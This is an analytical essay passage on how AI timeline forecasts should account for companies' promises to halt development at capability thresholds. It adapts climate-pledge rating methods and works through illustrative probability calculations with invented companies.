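Ratings also have weaknesses. They go out of date when a government changes, as the American reversal showed. A company that knows the criteria could raise its score just by having its lawyers write a more detailed policy. People whose promises or products are at stake may also pressure the rater. Carbon Brief cites complaints by some Republicans that the IEA discouraged investment in fossil fuels by projecting early peaks in demand. An organisation that rated AI companies while relying on them for access to their models would be less able to resist such pressure than the IEA.

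The most serious problem for a forecaster is that a rating isn't a probability. "High" might mean that governments keep 90% of such pledges or 40%, and many net-zero targets fall due too late to check soon. AI forecasters may learn sooner how often companies keep their promises, because companies are already reaching their thresholds.

### A procedure for company promises

A forecaster could adapt the method to AI companies as follows.

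1. List each promise separately. A promise to delay a release and a promise to stop training need separate entries, because only the latter is likely to move the milestone.
2. Ignore promises that wouldn't change anything, such as one whose safeguards will be ready before the model reaches the threshold.
3. Rate the rest on criteria published in advance. Legal force carries over directly. A published plan becomes a policy that names the threshold, the test, the scope of the halt and the condition for resuming. In place of current emissions, the forecaster can look at how close the safeguards are to completion.
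4. Mark the promises that depend on rivals, as the UN marks pledges that depend on finance, and calculate the forecast with and without them.
5. Publish a date for each level of trust, with a probability for each level.
6. Change the ratings according to rules written beforehand, and keep the old promises on record.

Applied to three current policies, the criteria give something like this. The ratings are rough judgments.

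| Promise | Legal force | Plan | Preparation | Dependence on rivals | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, halt at the Critical level | Weak | Clear levels, unclear scope | Some safeguards running when Astra reached the level | May relax if a rival releases a high-risk system | Medium |
| Anthropic, Appendix A | Weak | Numerical threshold, delay only "as needed" | Strong argument for safety still required | No promise if a close rival is careless | Low |
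| Google DeepMind, possible hold | Weak | A hold is only one option | Early-warning tests in use | Adoption may depend on rivals | Low |

These companies' pledges differ little in legal force, because the same state laws apply to all of them. OpenAI's rating should be provisional because the company is rewriting its framework.

The lowest level of trust would include only practices already in force, such as routine testing, monitoring and Anthropic's 14-day wait. The second level would add promises rated medium or better, and the third would add low-rated promises that don't depend on rivals. The top level would assume that every company keeps every promise, strictly read, and that rivals never provide an excuse to break one. Few people would expect the top level to happen, but it shows the most that existing promises could achieve.

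Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, and its rival, which is two months behind, have now each promised a four-month halt, and that neither would make up the lost time. The first arrival comes after 36 months if neither halts, 38 if only Larkfield does, and 40 if both do. A forecaster who gives these cases probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gets an average of 37.4 months. Someone who disagrees about how likely the companies are to halt can change the probabilities without changing the technical model.

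The rules for updating should weigh a company's conduct by how much the company gives up. A company that loosens its threshold shortly before reaching it should drop a level at once. One that completes a halt and loses its lead should rise, while one that only publishes a report on time should stay where it is.

If a forecaster scores a company only against its latest policy, the company will look more reliable each time it weakens that policy. Keeping the old promises on record avoids this. The UN report illustrates the same problem with climate benchmarks. If all the pledges were kept, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the path the UN now uses as its benchmark, but 25 billion tonnes above the path it used a year earlier. Rogelj stresses that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress. The gap shrank because the old path was out of reach and the UN replaced it with one on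 which warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C instead of 1.6°C.

### Where the comparison fails

According to the summary in Desdemona Despair, every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. A country that breaks a promise to avoid 20 billion tonnes therefore adds about 0.01°C, whether or not other countries keep their promises. This means a forecaster can rate each country separately, multiply each promised cut by the chance that it happens, and add up the results.

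Adding up separate ratings gives the wrong answer for the first arrival, because the value of each promise depends on whether the other company keeps its own. In the Larkfield example, Larkfield's halt alone delays the first arrival by two months and the rival's halt alone doesn't delay it, but the two together delay it by four months.

The expected delay also depends on whether the companies tend to halt together. Suppose each has a 50% chance of halting. If the chances are independent, the average delay is a month and a half. If both companies always make the same choice, it is two months, even though each company's chance of halting is still 50%. For emissions, the expected total would be the same in both cases. A forecaster of first arrival therefore has to estimate the chance of each combination of halts, which is manageable for half a dozen companies.

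Climate forecasters can also tell earlier whether a pledge is likely to be kept. A country that plans to halve its emissions in ten years should show some progress after three, and partial success still reduces warming. A company's promise to halt may look sound until the week its model reaches the threshold. Progress on safeguards is the nearest substitute for yearly emissions figures, but companies publish much less about it, and a company with half-finished safeguards can still decide to continue development.

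## What does a forecast look like with commitments included?

Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are working towards the same milestone. If nobody halts, Alder reaches it in 24 months, Birch in 28 and Cedar in 33. On that schedule, each company crosses its capability threshold 12 months before the milestone. Each has promised to halt there until its safeguards are ready, which takes 12 months. A halt stops all work towards the milestone, and the company never makes up the lost time.

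These inputs are illustrative, as are the probabilities that follow. They make the arithmetic easy to check and aren't estimates for any real company.

### Three companies, four outcomes

If only Alder halts, it arrives in month 36, but Birch arrives in month 28, so the first arrival is delayed by four months. If Birch also halts, Cedar arrives first in month 33, a delay of nine months. The first arrival is delayed by the full 12 months only if all three halt.

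| Who halts | Probability | Alder | Birch | Cedar | First arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 24 | 28 | 33 | 24 | 0 |
| Alder | 30% | 36 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 4 |
| Alder and Birch | 15% | 36 | 40 | 33 | 33 | 9 |
| All three | 5% | 36 | 40 | 45 | 36 | 12 |

The expected delay is

0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 12 = 3.15 months.

Alder halts for 12 months in half of these futures, so its own expected delay is six months. That is nearly twice the expected delay to the first arrival. The two delays would be equal only if Birch and Cedar always halted whenever Alder did.

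The table also assumes that Birch and Cedar, whose individual chances of halting are 20% and 5%, never halt unless Alder does. If all three companies decided independently, with the same individual chances, the expected delay would fall to 2.5 months, because Birch would sometimes halt while Alder carried on, which would cause no delay.

### Mean, median and late tail

In this example, the mean first arrival moves from month 24 to just after month 27. The 90th percentile, the month by which the milestone has a 90% chance of having arrived, moves from month 24 to month 33. The median again jumps, from month 24 to month 28, once the chance that nobody halts falls below 50%.

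The jump happens because the example pretends to know each company's speed exactly. A real forecast spreads the no-halt date over years. Suppose that the first arrival without halts has a 10% chance of coming within 12 months, 50% within 24 and 90% within 48, and that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Birch and Cedar stay four and nine months behind Alder in every future, and the four delays keep their probabilities. (This simplifies the fastest tenth of futures, in which Alder has already passed its threshold.)

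The last column of the next table changes one assumption by treating the safeguards as ready in time in every future where the first arrival would take 36 months or more, so nobody halts in those futures.

| First arrival, in months | No halts | Halts equally likely at any speed | No halts in slow futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 12 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Median | 24 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Mean | 27.8 | 30.9 | 30.2 |
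| 90th percentile | 48 | 51.7 | 48 |
| Chance within 24 months | 50% | 39% | 39% |

When halts are equally likely at any speed, the mean moves later by exactly 3.15 months, and the median and 90th percentile by slightly more. When the slow futures have no halts, the 90th percentile doesn't move. In every future with a halt, the milestone would otherwise have arrived before month 36, so even after a 12-month delay it arrives before month 48. The median still moves by 3.4 months, because it depends on futures in which the companies advance faster than their safeguards.

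The last column is probably more accurate for promises that depend on safeguards. Halts should therefore shift the early and middle part of a distribution and leave the late tail mostly unchanged. The tail is long for other reasons. The AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that when progress looks slow, uncertainty spreads over more years, partly because compute and the research workforce grow more slowly further into the future.

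### Two-week halts

OpenAI's general pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks or less. If each halt in the example lasts half a month, the first arrival is half a month late whenever Alder halts, because neither Birch nor Cedar can overtake it in two weeks. The expected delay is Alder's chance of halting multiplied by the length of its halt, which comes to a quarter of a month, or about a week. This shortcut works for any halt shorter than Alder's lead over the next company.

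Even if Alder were certain to halt, the delay would be only two weeks. Repeated halts could matter more. By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI's two pauses together were equivalent to 4 to 17 days of complete standstill. If Alder had a similar pair every year, it would be 8 to 34 days late after two years. Most of those halts would follow incidents rather than crossed thresholds, so the forecaster should include them even for a company that has promised nothing.

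### Safeguards that are ready early

If every company has its safeguards ready by the time it crosses its threshold, nobody halts and the delay is zero. If there is a 40% chance of this, and the original probabilities apply otherwise, the expected delay is 60% of 3.15 months, or about 1.9 months.

Finishing safeguards sooner, but still late, shortens the expected delay surprisingly little. If each company halts for six months instead of 12, the first arrival is four months late when Alder halts alone and six months late in the other two cases. The expected delay is then 2.4 months, so halving the halt removes only a quarter of the delay. The reduction is small because Alder halting alone is the most likely case with a halt, and Birch then arrives four months after Alder's original date whether the halt lasts six months or 12.

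### A law that binds all three

If a law makes all three companies halt for 12 months at their thresholds, the first arrival is 12 months late. If the law has a 20% chance of taking effect in time and the original probabilities apply without it, the expected delay is

0.20 × 12 + 0.80 × 3.15 = 4.9 months.

Each increase of ten percentage points in the law's probability adds about 0.9 months. The same increase in Alder's own chance of halting would add less, because a law also stops Birch and Cedar.

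The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little setup. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to check how companies use their compute, though the group would prefer auditors with extensive internal access. If that is right, the chance of a law depends more on politics than on technical preparation.

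A law that binds Alder, Birch and Cedar may not bind a fourth company abroad. If China would take about a year to catch up, as the group estimates, an American law could just about achieve the 12-month delay. Extending the halt to two years might not double the delay.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the original example at a time and holds the others fixed. In the row for Alder's chance of halting, the three cases with a halt keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

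| Input | Lower value | Expected delay | Higher value | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's chance of halting | 25% | 1.6 months | 100% | 6.3 months |
| Rivals join Alder's halt | Never | 2.0 months | Always | 6.0 months |
| Birch's distance behind Alder | 2 months | 2.6 months | 8 months | 4.4 months |
| Cedar's distance behind Alder | 4.5 months | 2.5 months | 18 months | 3.6 months |
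| Length of each halt | 6 months | 2.4 months | 24 months | 3.8 months |
| Share of the halt that becomes lasting delay | 40% | 2.2 months | 100% (as in the example) | 3.15 months |

The expected delay depends most on whether Alder halts and whether its rivals join it, and next on the distance to Birch. Forecasters know least about the first two inputs, so the range of plausible values is as wide as the table suggests. Lengthening the halt from six months to two years adds less than a month and a half to the expected delay, even though a company's policy would seem to be about the halt's length.

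The position of the threshold affects the delay only by changing how long the companies halt. If they crossed their thresholds six months before their milestones instead of 12, and still halted for 12 months, every delay in the example would be the same. But a later threshold would give them six more months to build safeguards, which would halve the halt. A forecaster should therefore study the threshold mainly to find out whether the safeguards will be late.

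Someone making a real forecast would therefore start by estimating the probability of each combination of halts, using ratings like those climate forecasters give to pledges. They would then estimate the gap between the leading companies, and only after that work out the details of any one halt.

### Updating the chance that a company complies

A forecaster can describe a belief about the compliance probability, p, with a beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each value of p a weight proportional to

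p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

A beta distribution with parameters a and b can represent a forecaster's uncertainty about p, the probability that a company keeps its promise. The mean of the distribution is a/(a+b). The forecaster adds 1 to a when a company keeps a promise and 1 to b when a company breaks one, so the starting values work like promises the forecaster has already seen. Setting both to 1 treats every value of p as equally likely. A sceptic might start with a = 1 and b = 4, for a mean of 20%, and someone more trusting with a = 4 and b = 1, for a mean of 80%.

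The arithmetic is trivial compared with deciding what to count. There are three candidates so far, and each is open to dispute.

- **OpenAI and Astra.** The partial halt counts as a kept promise on a lenient reading and a broken one on a strict reading.
- **Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause clause in February 2026.** A strict forecaster counts this as a broken promise. A lenient one leaves it out, because the condition for a halt hadn't arisen.
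- **Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research.** It isn't even clear when the company reached it. Zinner reported that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, whereas Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the share filing as saying only that the company "may imminently meet" it. From METR's investigation, Cotra herself concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. A strict forecaster who agrees with her could count a broken promise, since Anthropic kept developing. A lenient one would point out that Appendix A promises no delay when a close rival is careless.

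So the lenient count is one promise kept and none broken, and the strict count is none kept and three broken. Here is how each count changes the three starting assumptions, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Starting assumption | Mean before | Mean after lenient count | Mean after strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (a = 1, b = 4) | 20% | 33% (8–66%) | 13% (1–35%) |
| Flat (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 67% (22–97%) | 20% (1–53%) |
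| Trusting (a = 4, b = 1) | 80% | 83% (55–99%) | 50% (23–77%) |

The same public record supports estimates from 13% to 83%. If Alder's chance of halting varied across that range, the expected delay in the example would vary from under one month to over five. With a flat prior, the choice between the lenient and the strict count changes the mean estimate by 47 percentage points.

More data would only slowly narrow the disagreement over starting assumptions. The sceptic and the truster begin 60 points apart, and even if they agree on how to count every case, they need 25 cases to come within 10 points of each other. If cases keep arriving at the 2026 rate, AI will probably pass the milestone long before there are 25.

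Counting every case as a full observation is also too generous. The halt over Astra lasted weeks and OpenAI didn't lose its lead, so it is weak evidence about a year-long halt. A forecaster could add 0.2 to *a* instead of 1, which is still a guess but a better one. That would raise a flat start from 50% to 55% instead of 67%.

If Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, a simulation starting in December 2026 should sample whether the company slows down later, not whether it halts at the moment of crossing, since that moment has passed.

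### How big is the shift next to other uncertainties?

An expected delay of 3.15 months is small compared with the ranges forecasters publish. Kokotajlo's August range for the Automated Coder spans 39 months from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the delay is about 8% of that range. It is about 1% or less of Halstead's and Lifland's August ranges.

Forecasters' ordinary revisions are also larger. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median by about a year and a half between two updates three months apart. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues tried different methods for the superhuman AI researcher milestone and got medians up to about 16 months apart.

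In his August forecast, Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because the model seemed too confident, according to the AI Futures Project. His median was January 2029, so his probability rises by about ten points over the following year. A 3.15-month delay from the illustrative halts would therefore lower his 60% forecast by about three points, less than a third of the reduction he made for his general doubts about the model.

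The published ranges may also be too narrow. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that by November AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance. METR found that varying a single parameter of the model shifted the result by 21 years, which is 80 times the expected delay. METR thought estimates of uplift would narrow this down much better than the time horizon could, and in August the AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight.

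Halts still matter. Most published ranges are widest in the late tail, where there is plenty of time to develop safeguards. But Kokotajlo's 10th percentile and median in August were only ten months apart, and 3.15 months is almost a third of that gap.

Halts can have an even larger effect on forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline. In the example with uncertain speeds, halts lowered the chance of a first arrival within 24 months from 50% to 39%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The 11-point drop in the example is about a third of the gap between their estimates. A delay of a few months would barely change Erdil's median date for full automation, which is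 2040.

So the forecasters who most need to include halts are the ones who expect the milestone soon.

### A reporting standard

A forecaster can publish all this in three short parts.

1. **The forecast without halts.** Give the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile, with the date of the forecast and the exact condition. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* is a good model for the wording, because it assumes "no government or self-imposed slowdown". "Self-imposed" makes it clear that the condition excludes a company's own halt, which "as fast as is technically feasible" leaves readers to work out. The forecast also rules out catastrophes and serious supply-chain disruptions, and those belong on separate lines so that nobody mistakes them for the effect of promises.
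2. **The forecast with halts.** Give the same percentiles for the same milestone, from the same simulated futures, so that the technical assumptions can't differ.
3. **The assumptions that separate them.** List the chance of each combination of halts, the length and scope of a halt, the gaps between companies, the share of lost time that companies recover, and the cases behind the compliance probability.

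In his August forecast, Halstead already did this for another adjustment by publishing the model's probabilities next to his own and explaining the difference. Readers who trust the model more than he does can use its 70%.

Applied to the example, with halts equally likely at any speed, the whole report fits in one table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | First company to reach it |
| Without halts | 12, 24 and 48 months; no government or self-imposed slowdown |
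| With halts | 14, 27 and 52 months |
| Who halts | Nobody 50%, Alder 30%, Alder and Birch 15%, all three 5% |
| Each halt | 12 months, all work, no time recovered |
| Gaps | Birch 4 months behind Alder, Cedar 9 |
| Basis for the probabilities | Illustrative; no cases counted |
| Left out | Halts after incidents, new laws, companies abroad |

The "left out" row shows readers that the forecast with halts is still conditional. If a new law makes all three companies halt, the forecaster can add that case and its probability without changing the technical forecast. If a halt happens, the forecaster should keep the old table online so that others can see which assumption failed.
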